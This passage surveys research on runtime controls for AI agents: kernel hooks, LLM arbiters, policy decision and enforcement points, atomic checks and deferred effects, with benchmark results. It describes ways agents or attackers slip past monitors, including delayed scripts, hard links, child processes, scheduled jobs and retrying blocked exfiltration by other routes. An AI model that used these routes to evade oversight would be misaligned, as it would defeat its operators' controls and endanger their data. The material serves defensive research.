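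Without the explanations, the same engine still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections. It complied after 97.7% when the message named the broken rule and suggested a remedy, such as running the tests first. This is a good reason to return a readable message with a refusal, since an agent that receives a bare error may try another route.

The scoring exaggerates that contrast, however. The judge's instructions count a notice as a success if the agent receives it and it identifies the violation, so a rule that only notifies has almost no way to succeed in the version without explanations. They also count any warning during a compliant trace as an error, which probably explains why the number of disturbed traces fell from 18 to 1 when the researchers turned the explanations off.

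An outcome can also count as "correct" without the action being blocked. If an agent made a forbidden commit, received a notice and then ran the tests, the judge would count the violation as handled correctly. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 86 successes involved a refusal. The 75.8% measures how often the agent and the control together ended up complying with the rule, not the share of forbidden actions that ActPlane prevented.

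The judge's consistency is less of a concern than its instructions. In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B served as the tested agent, the filter and the judge. When the researchers repeated the test with a DeepSeek model in those roles, ActPlane scored 77.4% and still came first. They also reviewed the cases the judge had marked for review and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with every judgement.

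The benchmark's cases favour a kernel control. Two-thirds of the violations take an indirect route, and the benchmark leaves out rules about reasoning, style and file contents, which make up 55% of the policies in the underlying study. A harness hook or a linter could enforce some of those rules, but ActPlane could not. The experiment is good evidence that kernel hooks catch indirect actions that tool-level checks miss. It does not show how often agents take indirect routes in ordinary work, which determines how much an operator would gain.

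ActPlane also raised false alarms, wrongly interfering with 18 of the 76 compliant traces (24%). In 17 of those cases, the cause was that a language model had translated a rule too broadly. Rules translated too narrowly caused it to miss violations. After one revision based on the missed violations, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 correctly, but it was tested on the same traces that had exposed the mistakes.

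Results on other people's benchmarks were more modest or came with more qualifications. On 21 coding tasks from OctoBench, compliance scores rose by 2.8 points with ActPlane, and implementation and testing scores rose by 9.7 points. The larger safety test used 361 workplace and assistant tasks from OpenAgentSafety. Without a control, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped the harmful operation in 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it.

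In that test, a language model wrote a policy for each task from the task's description before the agent started. Each task asks for something that requires an unsafe side effect, so the description often names the file or command to protect. An operator would find it harder to stop an attack that arrives later, for example in a web page the agent reads halfway through an innocent task.

ActPlane added little running time. With 32 rules loaded, replaying 68 recorded tool actions took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, which creates many processes and opens many files, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown reached 8.4%. Some single operations slowed much more. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules, but agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes seconds per turn. No rule fired during these tests,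 so the results exclude the time taken by a refusal and the agent's second attempt.

### Adding context to kernel events

ActPlane narrows the semantic gap by having someone define in advance what an action means, using a rule about labels, files and commands. Other systems try to infer the meaning while the agent runs or afterwards.

AgentSight, the monitor that links the agent's conversation with kernel events, captures the conversation by attaching probes to the read and write functions of encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. The text is unencrypted at that point, and the agent needs no changes. A filter in the kernel tracks the agent's child processes and discards events from the rest of the machine.

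Besides the password-file attack, Zheng and colleagues report two faults that AgentSight found. One agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and six coding agents working on one project delayed each other by locking files. Across three development tasks, AgentSight increased running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%.

These demonstrations include no count of missed attacks or false alarms. The method also depends on clues that an attacker could weaken. AgentSight matches events with model replies within a window of at most half a second, so a script that waits a minute before acting falls outside it. AgentSight would then have to rely on process ancestry and matching file names to link the script's actions to the reply.

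Tracking ancestry also fails if a program outside the agent's process tree runs the script. For example, the agent might write `sync.py` in the afternoon and the machine's task scheduler might run it at night. Agent-Warden handles this case by marking files as well as processes. When a marked process writes a file, the file is marked too, and so is any process that later reads it. A child process also passes its mark to its parent when it ends, even if no data passed between them. In a controlled test, Cui and colleagues used these marks to reconstruct a chain across processes that was missing from the application's own log. They measured an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%.

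Agent-Warden updates its marks only after an operation has succeeded, which keeps failed reads and writes from creating false links. Because it acts only after the fact, it cannot block anything, and its graph leaves out attempts that another control blocked. It records processes and ordinary files but not network connections or the user's purpose. It could therefore trace the night-time run of `sync.py` back to the agent, but not show that the script sent anything.

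AgentBouncer asks a language model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter, to judge whether the pending operation is necessary and whether it is safe before it runs. The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for that call and the operation itself. The less necessary the operation appears, the more certain the arbiter must be of its safety before allowing it. The arbiter might therefore allow a change to the shell's start-up file when the user has asked for a new search path, but refuse the same change when the task is to edit a README.

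Asking a model about every operation would be far too slow. An average task in the experiment involved about 28,000 checks. A list of 60 generally permitted operations covered nearly 97% of them, and stored verdicts from earlier in the task covered most of the rest, so the arbiter made only 7.8 decisions per task. Stored verdicts can go stale, which is part of the question of how to separate a decision from its enforcement. Even with so few calls to the model, the average task took 79% longer, 108 seconds instead of 60.

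When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8% of the bugs. With the arbiter, the control was usable, but 36 of the 340 attacks got through, mostly ones in which a single operation looked harmless, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The arbiter also did not receive the contents of file writes, which partly explains why 5 of 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's start-up file succeeded.

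AgentBouncer combines two placements for network traffic. A kernel event for a web request shows little more than an address and port, so AgentBouncer refuses direct outside connections and forces the traffic through a gateway that decrypts it. In one attack, a script read a system configuration file and posted it to an unknown server. The arbiter usually allowed the read but refused the post every time, because the gateway supplied the server's name and the contents. But AgentBouncer keeps no label from the earlier read, so with `sync.py` the verdict would depend on whether the arbiter recognised the destination or the contents of the request as suspicious.

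*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prediction with a trial run. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, so the real files stay unchanged during the trial. It records the system calls and translates them into a short list of actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file to this host". If a policy with labels like ActPlane's allows these actions, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

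In one example, an agent uploads a harmless `report.txt`, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy has changed the file's label. A check of the command's text alone would produce the same result both times.

Tether cannot trial network requests in the same way, because a request cannot be undone once it has reached another server. Instead, a local gateway holds each request while the policy checks the actions so far, and then forwards or drops it. If a command sends a permitted request and later does something forbidden, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot take back the request.

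Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. Some of the runs included a hidden harmful task. Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. They compared it with Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second language model reviews proposed actions. With its standard rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it wrongly stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught only 89.2% of the attacks. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either case.

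The perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can interpret. This excludes background processes and database queries, although a stricter policy can forbid them altogether. It also excludes attacks that make harmful changes to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require content inspection that no formal monitor can provide.

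The other qualification is that the researchers refined their policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs. They wrote the task-specific settings without using information about the hidden tasks, but they used those trials to improve the shared rules. The score could well be lower on a benchmark that played no part in the design.

Tether's translation from system calls to actions can also introduce errors, and its mathematical proofs about the policy do not cover the translation. A language model that tried to evade an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts, in part because the translation missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero. Some programs move data through shared memory or io_uring, a Linux interface that bypasses the usual read and write calls. Tether blocks both because it cannot follow the data there.

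Better engineering is unlikely to remove some of the remaining false alarms. When an agent searches a whole disk with `grep -r`, the command opens every file it can, including secret ones, even if the agent needs only one line from a public file. Tether treats the agent as having read the secrets and restricts what it may do next. This accounted for 17 of the 74 false alarms. ActPlane's labels would spread in the same way, because system calls show which files a process read but not which parts of them it used.

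## Separating the policy decision from its enforcement

A hook that can refuse an action needs a verdict, but another component can supply it. In AgentBouncer, for instance, a process outside the kernel computes the verdict. Security engineers have long built decision and enforcement as separate components, which makes rules easier to manage but can lengthen the check-to-use gap.

### The standard parts

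The UN telecommunications agency's edition of XACML, a language for writing access rules, describes access control as deciding whether to allow a request and then enforcing that decision (ITU, 2006). The first version, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), named the parts of an access control system, and many designs for agents still use those names.

Suppose a company's purchasing agents share a monthly budget of 100 euros, and one of them wants to pay a supplier 60. In XACML's scheme, the request goes through these steps:

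1. A finance manager has already written the rule at the policy administration point: agents may pay approved suppliers as long as the month's total stays within 100.
2. The agent requests the payment. The policy enforcement point, here a wrapper around the payment tool, intercepts the request and makes it wait.
3. A context handler translates the request into the terms that the rule uses.
4. The context handler asks the policy information point for missing facts, such as whom the agent is working for, how much the company has spent this month and today's date.
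5. The policy decision point applies the rule to these facts and returns a verdict.
6. The wrapper makes the payment or refuses it. It also carries out any obligations attached to the verdict, such as notifying the budget's owner.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide written for NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar division. "Zero trust" means that a request gets no special treatment for coming from inside the organisation's network. The guide's decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The policy administrator has a different job from XACML's policy administration point, where people write the rules. CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture* adds that decisions travel over a control channel separate from the application's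 traffic.

### What the separation gains and costs

One decision point can serve many enforcement points. The payment wrapper, a web gateway and a mail adapter can all use the same rules, so raising the budget takes one edit instead of three. The finance manager can also review the rule without reading the agent's code. The enforcement point can be small, since it only intercepts a request, gets a decision and carries it out. This helps meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the checking mechanism completely, although the decision point has to be correct too.

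A single edit can also spread a mistake to every agent at once, and even loosening a rule can break legitimate work. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language with a formally verified enforcement core, gives the example of a task that may delete objects A and B once each. The first permission on the task's list covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. The monitor counts each call against the first matching permission that still has quota. If an administrator extends the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and a later deletion of B fails because the remaining permission covers only A. The agent could also delete A twice, which the old list did not allow.

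Agenra can check a proposed revision for this kind of damage before anyone installs it. In a test on 51 revisions that its designers wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. Passing this check doesn't mean a revision is safe. For example, raising the number of times an agent may send a report breaks no workflow but permits a second, unwanted send.

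Separation also adds delay. A decision point in the same process can answer almost immediately, while one on another machine adds a network round trip, and one that calls a language model can take seconds. Caching earlier verdicts or facts reduces the delay but increases the chance that they are out of date. AgentBouncer has this risk because it reuses verdicts from earlier in a task. A remote decision point can also become unreachable, so the operator has to choose whether the enforcement point then fails open or fails closed.

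The translation in step 3 can also lose information. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) points out that existing policy engines usually evaluate a request from a single caller. But a person may have delegated authority to a planning agent, which then passed it to a second agent that calls the tool. If the request names only the second agent, the decision point cannot check whether the person was entitled to delegate the action.

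### One decision carried out in four places

In Tallam's architecture, a "reasoning plane" makes a single decision about each action, based on the whole chain of delegation and what has happened in the session so far. Four enforcement planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) then carry out that decision using controls the organisation already has.

When an agent tries to e-mail a report to a customer, the reasoning plane might allow the message but require the removal of bank details. The data plane would remove them, the identity plane would issue a credential for this task only, the network plane would allow connections only to the mail server, and the endpoint plane would restrict the agent's process. If each plane made its own policy decision, the network plane might approve the connection to the mail server without any information about the bank details.

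In this design, an agent has only the unexpired permissions shared by every person and agent in the chain. If the person may read and send reports but the planning agent received only the right to read them, no agent further down the chain can send one.

The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from planning to writing the audit record. It can allow, deny, pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back an action. Pausing, escalating and deferring are all forms of "hold". Rolling back repairs an effect after it has happened, so it cannot replace a block when the effect is irreversible.

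An action goes ahead only if every plane that applies to it confirms its part. This rule fails closed, but the designer has more to coordinate. For example, if the identity plane has issued a credential and the data plane then refuses, something has to revoke the credential before the agent can use it elsewhere.

Tallam reports that the core of the policy engine makes a decision in under ten microseconds, not counting the work of the four enforcement planes. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees but does not formally prove them, and leaves testing with live agents to later work.

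### Deciding and enforcing at one tool boundary

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put both the policy decision and its enforcement in a proxy between the agent and its tools. They call this out-of-band policy enforcement because the policy is outside the agent's reasoning and the agent cannot change it. The proxy is still inline in the sense used here, because each tool call waits for a verdict.

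The proxy holds the credential for the service behind it, such as the issue tracker Jira. A connector translates each call into a typed operation on a named resource. The data owner's policy then sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy, specific to the agent, can only narrow those permissions. An agent's developer therefore cannot restore access that the data owner withheld.

The gate returns deny, defer or permit. If it permits the call, the proxy can narrow the request before sending it and remove records or fields from the reply before the agent receives them. For an agent that summarises one engineering project, the proxy might limit the search to that project and remove the customer contacts field from the results.

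This depends on the connector having a description of what each tool accepts and returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement of 1,856 tools on popular servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Only 234 of the tools declared the structure of their output. Someone would have to write and maintain output descriptions for the rest, or the policy would have no reliable field names to refer to.

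The evaluation used simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, with 71 tasks and four models. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate for agents whose prompts included data-handling rules fell from 57.6% to 0.2% when the researchers added the proxy. The drop was 41.2 percentage points when each of the 35 groups of related scenarios counted equally.

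The agents also completed fewer requests with the proxy, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. But many of the completions without it had exposed protected data, and the proxy raised the rate of safe, useful completions by 21.8 percentage points. It couldn't control what an agent inferred from permitted data, and in four trials the final answer contained an exact protected value that had never reached the agent.

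For held calls, the released software shows only that nothing goes out while a call is waiting. It does not resume calls after approval, so the evaluation provides little evidence on whether an approval would still be valid when the call ran.

### The argument for atomic decisions

Fernandez (2026) argues in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that a system that evaluates an action in one step and executes it in another cannot guarantee that the action is still admissible when it runs. Fernandez defines admissibility, written Adm(s, a), as depending on both the current state s and the action a. For example, a payment of 60 may be within a company's spending limit when the company has spent nothing, but exceed it once the company has spent 50.

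The proof is a single sequence of events:

check a in state s → an outside event e changes s to s* → execute a in state s*

If Adm(s, a) is true and Adm(s*, a) is false, the system has executed an inadmissible action even though its check was correct. In an atomic system, the check and the state change are one indivisible step, so event e comes either before both or after both. If e comes before, the check refuses the action. If e comes after, the action was admissible when it happened.

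The proof relies on these assumptions:

- At least one action that the system allows can become inadmissible because of an outside event.
- The system cannot prevent, delay or reorder outside events.
- An outside event can occur between the check and the execution.
- The check uses the current state and cannot predict later ones.

The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, which include that a relevant fact can change at the wrong moment. The paper's account of repairs that fail is more useful. A more detailed rule still evaluates the old state. A live database gives the check fresher facts, but they can change after the check reads them. Repeating the check just before execution shortens the gap in which facts can change but does not eliminate it.

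Fernandez classes Open Policy Agent (a widely used policy engine), Amazon's Cedar policy language and Amazon's cloud access control as "split" systems. The argument applies to systems that leave the interval between decision and execution unprotected, so a designer can keep the components separate by protecting that interval. Fernandez counts a system as atomic if it takes a lock before the decision and releases it after the execution, or if it puts both in a single database transaction. Fernandez also accepts a separate policy engine inside an atomic enforcement layer.

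The protection has to cover every fact the rule uses. Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of machines, can call an outside checker before it stores a new object. Fernandez calls this partially atomic. The decision is closely tied to storing that one object, but a quota shared with other objects can change in the meantime. Similarly, a transaction that writes a payment to two databases together does not protect a policy check made before the transaction began.

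A lock also causes delays when decisions are slow. If a person takes an hour to approve a payment, locking the budget for that hour stops every other payment. The alternative is to decide without a lock and check for changes at the end, as *Authority at Commit Time* does. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control.

### Two payments of 60 from a budget of 100

Suppose a company has spent nothing this month, and two purchasing agents, A and B, each ask to pay 60 at about the same time. The budget record holds the total spent and a version number that goes up with every change.

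| Event | Separate checks | Version check at commit |
|---|---|---|
| A asks to pay 60 | The total is 0, so the verdict is allow | The total is 0 at version 7, so the verdict is allow |
| B asks to pay 60 | The total is still 0, so the verdict is allow | The total is still 0 at version 7, so the verdict is allow |
| A's payment commits | The total becomes 60 | The version is still 7, so the total becomes 60 and the version becomes 8 |
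| B's payment commits | The total becomes 120 | The version is now 8, so the database rejects the update |
| B's request is evaluated again | This never happens | 60 + 60 is more than 100, so the verdict is deny |

Both verdicts were correct when the decision point reached them. The version check works because the database compares the version and changes the total in one step. If B had asked for 30, its first attempt would also have failed, but the new evaluation would have allowed the request, bringing the total to 90.

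The database could instead test the limit directly and add 60 only if the total is 40 or less. This avoids the unnecessary retry for the payment of 30. A version check is more general because it also works when the rule depends on something a database cannot easily test, such as a person's judgement about the invoice.

Some races do less harm. In one of Fernandez's examples, an administrator removes an agent's editing role between the check and the agent's write to a file. If the gap is a few milliseconds, the result is usually the same as if the agent had written just before losing the role, which was allowed. But two properly checked payments can't produce a total of 120 in either order. Rules about totals therefore need protection even when the gap is very short, while keeping the gap short may be enough for many rules about permissions.

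The assumption that the system cannot delay outside events is also too pessimistic for this example. B's payment is an outside event for A, but both payments go through the same wrapper, which can make one wait. If the bank could deduct a fee from the same budget, however, the wrapper could not delay the fee, so only the bank could check the balance and make the payment in one step.

The version check protects the budget record, not the payment, which happens at the bank. The wrapper should therefore reserve the 60 in the record before it sends the payment. If it paid first, both payments could go out before the total changed. But if it reserves first and the payment fails, the record includes 60 that nobody spent.

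Agenra counts each call against its quota before the tool runs, and still counts the call if the tool fails, partly because a failed call may still have had an effect. This can block a legitimate retry, but it prevents an agent from exceeding the limit by repeating a call whose outcome is unknown.

Agenra's proofs also assume that each call finishes before the next begins. The two payments then can't conflict, as long as both agents draw on the same counter, because A's charge is complete before B's check. The deployment has to ensure that calls run in this way. An operator could put all calls in a queue, but then one slow tool would delay everything behind it. Letting calls overlap and queuing only the charges might also be safe, but Shivakumar and colleagues exclude overlapping calls from their proofs.

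For rules that depend on past events, Millstone and colleagues similarly require the gate to read a settled history and decisions about the same limit to happen one at a time. Their released software does not yet include rules about totals, so something else would have to enforce the budget.

### Execution tokens that work once

Some designs carry the verdict to the enforcement point as a token. In the Agent Control Protocol, which Fernandez presents as an atomic system, each action needs a single-use cryptographic token. The protocol issues and consumes the token in the same operation on its ledger, so the verdict is based on the same state that the action changes.

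Single-use tokens alone would not protect the budget. If the decision point issued one token to A and another to B while the total was 0, each agent could use its token once and together they would spend 120. Single use prevents A from paying twice on the same approval, but to prevent the overspend as well, the ledger has to record the 60 when A's token is issued or consumed. Facts outside the ledger, such as the balance at the bank, can still change before the bank acts.

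A system can also return "escalate" and leave the decision to a person. Fernandez shows that this moves the problem to the moment of approval. The state may have changed while the person was deciding, so the system must check the action against the current state and execute it in the same step. Otherwise, an approval given at noon could release a payment that became inadmissible a minute later.

### Approvals that last for days

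In many offices, far more than a minute passes between approval and action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval.

The design separates approval from allowance. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, and an allowance is the controller's permission to act on that decision now. With each decision, the controller stores every fact and rule version it used. If any of these changes, the controller cancels the allowance and evaluates the action again. In the example, it holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer.

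A cancelled allowance stays cancelled even if the old value returns. If someone corrected the $7,200 back to $4,800, the controller would still make a new decision, whereas checking only the amount at the time of payment would let the claim through. Requiring a new decision makes sense if the correction deserves review, but it adds work.

Immediately before the payment, the tool's connector confirms that the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the controller's log between this check and when the connector sends the request. The guarantee also requires every relevant event to reach the log in time. If the new estimate is still in an employee's inbox, the payment goes ahead. The guarantee ends when the connector sends the request, so the case can still change before the bank completes the payment. If the bank's reply is lost, a retry could pay the claim twice, so the controller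 attaches a key that identifies repeated requests.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, with no live agent. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after it was given. The controller identified all 15, held 14 of the actions and arranged compensation for the other, which had already gone out. A system that checked only at approval identified none.

That comparison was bound to favour the controller, because the other system had no later check. The researchers acknowledge that a policy check at the time of sending would find many of the same changes. The controller's disadvantages are clearer. It sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler system. It also held one harmless action because the amount had changed, although it stayed within the same approval limit.

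The choice of facts to track affects how often the controller repeats evaluations and cancels valid allowances. In five further cases, the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval. A version of the controller that reacted to any change in the case made 74 new evaluations and cancelled five valid allowances. The version that tracked only the facts behind each decision did neither. But the researchers had listed those facts by hand, and a missing entry would leave an outdated approval in force.

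### Holding the effect until there is more evidence

A verdict can also be wrong because it comes before the agent's later actions have shown what an earlier action was for. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a guide from an untrusted website while setting up a project. One step in the guide is to add a script that Git will run before every commit. Many projects use such scripts for legitimate purposes, so neither allowing nor refusing the script is clearly right.

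Kairos places a monitor outside the agent's virtual machine. A policy releases effects that rest on trusted sources, refuses those that break an explicit rule and defers the rest. A deferred effect doesn't reach the outside world, but the agent continues as if it had. In the example, the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, and the policy refuses the request. A decision "oracle", which can be a language model or a person, then has the evidence to discard the script.

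Like Tether, the monitor holds file changes by writing them to a separate layer, which it can later merge or delete. It holds requests that would change something on another server by pausing them and giving the agent a stand-in reply. It cannot do this when the agent fetches a page, because the agent needs the contents, so the oracle has to decide before the request is sent. If the oracle refuses a held effect, the monitor notifies the agent, whose context may still contain the stand-in reply.

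Kairos therefore works like an edit automaton. When it suppresses an action, it sends the agent a stand-in reply so that the agent can continue, but this works only while nothing important depends on the real result.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the content that an agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. When the researchers refused every effect that the policy would have deferred, attacks succeeded about as often as with the full system, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. So the policy provided most of the security, and deferral with the oracle let the agent complete more ordinary tasks.

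Holding effects reduces utility more in longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without protection. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter, rather than the virtual machine, passed the calls to Kairos. The results therefore test the decisions and the stand-in replies more than the system's ability to hold real files and connections. In separate measurements, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request.

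Kairos bases its decisions on the record of one agent's actions, so it addresses missing evidence about that agent but not changes made by others. Suppose two agents run behind separate Kairos monitors, and each has a payment of 60 on hold. Both oracles could find the payments legitimate and release them, and the company would spend 120 unless the budget record's total or version was also checked when each payment committed.

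## Choosing between one shared sensor and two independent ones

A hook that can block an agent's action already has much of what an operator would want in a log, such as the process, the file or address, and the verdict. Logging from the same hook therefore adds the least overhead. A second sensor adds more, and its records sometimes conflict with those of the first, but it may catch actions that the first missed.

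### What sharing offers

Two open-source tools for Linux servers show the contrast. Tetragon filters, reports and blocks events inside the kernel. Falco's designers built it for detection. As Galletta points out, its rules observe system calls through tracepoints, so an alert comes after the kernel has carried out the call. An operator who also wants a reaction can add a separate engine, Falco Talon. Its *Overview* describes Talon as still in alpha and reacting to Falco's events within milliseconds, but a script can delete a file in less time.

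With one sensor, the log and the block use the same definition of an event. Two independent sensors can differ even on what counts as reading a file. In *Security superpowers with eBPF and Tetragon*, Rice (2025) demonstrates a policy under which a single `cat` of a monitored file produces two "read" events. Galletta's policy compiler, BPFENCE, ties "read" to the opening of the file, so the same command would probably count once. An operator who blocked reads with one tool and counted them with the other would get two totals for the same behaviour, each correct under its own tool's definition.

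The sensors also have to identify processes consistently. Linux reuses process numbers, so a log that identifies processes only by number could link one program's read to another program's connection. Tetragon gives each run of a program its own identifier and records the parent's identifier with it. BPFENCE clears a process's history when it exits, so a later process with the same number does not inherit that history. Two independent sensors would each need such a scheme, plus a way to translate between the two schemes.

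Lower overhead is the easiest advantage of a shared sensor to measure. Galletta timed a program that opened and closed files. Each open and close took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor, and a monitor with one rule added 240. Working out the file's path took about 70% of the added time. A monitor with 20 rules added 295 nanoseconds, or about 3 more for each extra rule. So once a sensor has worked out what happened, applying another rule takes very little time, apart from writing any log entry. A second sensor that worked out the path again would add most of the 240 nanoseconds again.

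On a busy web server, a BPFENCE policy reduced throughput by 5.5%, from 155,798 requests per second to 147,223. Rice, who works for the company behind Tetragon, puts its overhead at under 2% for core tasks such as tracking which programs run. An independent study that Galletta cites measured overheads of 9.79% for Tetragon and 9.96% for Falco in a test of starting programs. Running both would presumably add more overhead than running either alone. Agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, so avoiding that extra overhead matters less for them than for a web server.

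Sharing also makes it easier to move a policy from recording to blocking. Tetragon's *Enforcement Mode* describes a setting that skips a policy's enforcement actions without changing the policy. An operator can load a policy in "monitor" mode, check what it matches, and switch it to "enforce" with one command while it runs. Wazuh, which makes security software, recommends the same order for its endpoint product: "collect, tune, then enforce".

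Falco's tracepoint rules are harder to change from alerting to blocking. One of its default rules alerts when an untrusted program reads a sensitive file. To make it block the read, Galletta had to attach the rule to a Linux Security Module hook instead. A Tetragon example that logs the loading of kernel modules needed only a different action to block it, since its hooks were already in suitable places.

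The operator has to choose the right action as well as the right hook. Like ActPlane, Tetragon can refuse a call before it runs (an override) or kill the process with a signal. Rice's slides present both as ways to keep a bad action from completing, but according to Tetragon's *Enforcement*, a kill signal sent during a write does not guarantee that the data stays out of the file, and operators who need that guarantee should combine the signal with an override.

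### What a shared kernel sensor can remember

Many of the rules given to agents require memory of past events, and Galletta's compiler, BPFENCE, shows how much of this tracking the kernel can do. One of its policies targets an attacker who reads a private SSH key, connects to another machine on port 22 and then runs a command. Each step is ordinary by itself. BPFENCE generates three small kernel programs that share a table. The first sets a flag when the process reads a key. The second sets another flag if the same process then connects to port 22. The third kills the process if it tries to run a program while the second flag is set.

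As in ActPlane, the alert and the refusal come from the same decision, because one block of code writes the alert and then refuses the call or kills the process.

The shared table can also hold deadlines and counts, so one sensor can enforce some rules and measure others. One of Galletta's policies kills a process that tries to write to the system's user list after starting a shell. The same policy also raises an alert if a process leaves a file open for more than 30 seconds. The kernel programs run only when an event arrives, so a separate process periodically checks for expired deadlines.

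The kernel limits these programs to a fixed amount of memory, which the operator sets in advance. When the table of deadlines is full, a new entry replaces the least recently used one. The published design also seems to keep only one deadline per process for each rule. If so, a process that opened two files in quick succession would lose the first deadline, and the log would undercount violations.

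Galletta tested seven policies, each with one program that imitated an attack and one that did similar but harmless work. All fourteen results were correct. Seven harmless programs are too few to estimate how often the policies would disturb normal work. The guarantees also apply only if the attacker isn't trying to get around the policy.

### Why an operator might separate them

The main risk of sharing one sensor is that an action it misses is neither stopped nor recorded. Galletta describes two ways around a policy that could lead to this. If the policy follows one process at a time, an attacker can read the key in one process and make the connection from a child process. If it identifies a file by its path, the attacker can give the file a second name with a hard link. BPFENCE has countermeasures for both. Without them, the log would look like that of a program that followed the policy,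 though a gateway that logged all outgoing traffic would still have recorded the connection.

Another reason is that an inline check has to be quick. macOS kills a security program that fails to answer an event before its deadline, as a developer explains in the forum post *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*. Falco's developers argue for doing little work in the kernel because code there can slow the application and receives only the raw arguments of a system call, which are hard to connect with other events. An out-of-band monitor can take a minute to ask a language model about a suspicious sequence.

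Blocking also requires authority that some monitors do not need. This difference is smaller inside the kernel, because even a monitor that only watches needs high privileges to load programs there. The damage a mistake can do differs more. BPFENCE's programs take effect as soon as the loader attaches them. If the loader attached a blocking policy before filling in the list of processes it covers, the policy would briefly apply to every process on the machine. The same mistake in a monitor would add some unwanted lines to the log. Galletta's loader fills in the list first, but every blocking sensor needs this kind of care, and a fault in a privileged one can take down the machine.

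Blocking also changes the behaviour that the operator is trying to measure. Suppose an operator wants to know how often agents try to send data from `.env` to the network. In monitor mode, `sync.py` connects once and the log records one attempt. In enforce mode, the connection fails, the agent tries `curl` and then a different port, and the log records three. The agent might instead read the explanation for the block and give up, so it doesn't make later attempts that it otherwise would have. Turning on blocking can therefore raise or lower the number of attempts, even if the agent's initial tendency to send the data hasn't changed.

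The share of runs with at least one attempt is a better measure for that comparison, because the agent hasn't yet met a refusal when it makes its first attempt. This works only if agents carry no memory of refusals from earlier runs.

### An observer that never intervenes

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents in daily use in which one audit also applied fixes. That audit caused three incidents before the operators restricted it to dry runs by default and adopted the standing rule "audit observes, never mutates." Three incidents in one system do not show how common the problem is, but they are a practical reason not to let a measuring tool make changes.

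Wu built a new observer under this rule. It looks for failures that reach the user as fluent text, such as when the system turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Each morning, the observer checks the system's output against five fixed rules. If one matches, a language model reads the text and must support any failure it reports with an exact quote from that text.

The observer has a "shadow" mode, which only reports, and an "on" mode, which lowers quality scores and alerts a person. Neither mode blocks or repairs anything. In tests on stored cases, the fixed rules caught all six known failures, flagged none of four sound texts and missed all four failures of a new kind. During 26 days in shadow mode and 12 in "on" mode, the observer reported nothing. Wu therefore treats its live precision as undefined, so the deployment is not evidence that the observer works on new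 failures.

The study also contains an argument against fully separate sensors. Wu added the observer to an existing daily job because another job would have needed its own schedule, status file and watchdog, and faults can go unnoticed at each connection between parts. Three of the five rules reuse the system's existing code for preventing fabrication. This keeps prevention and observation consistent, but a mistake in that code would affect both. The observer also runs on the same machine as the system it monitors, and the study lost a day of data when that machine shut down.

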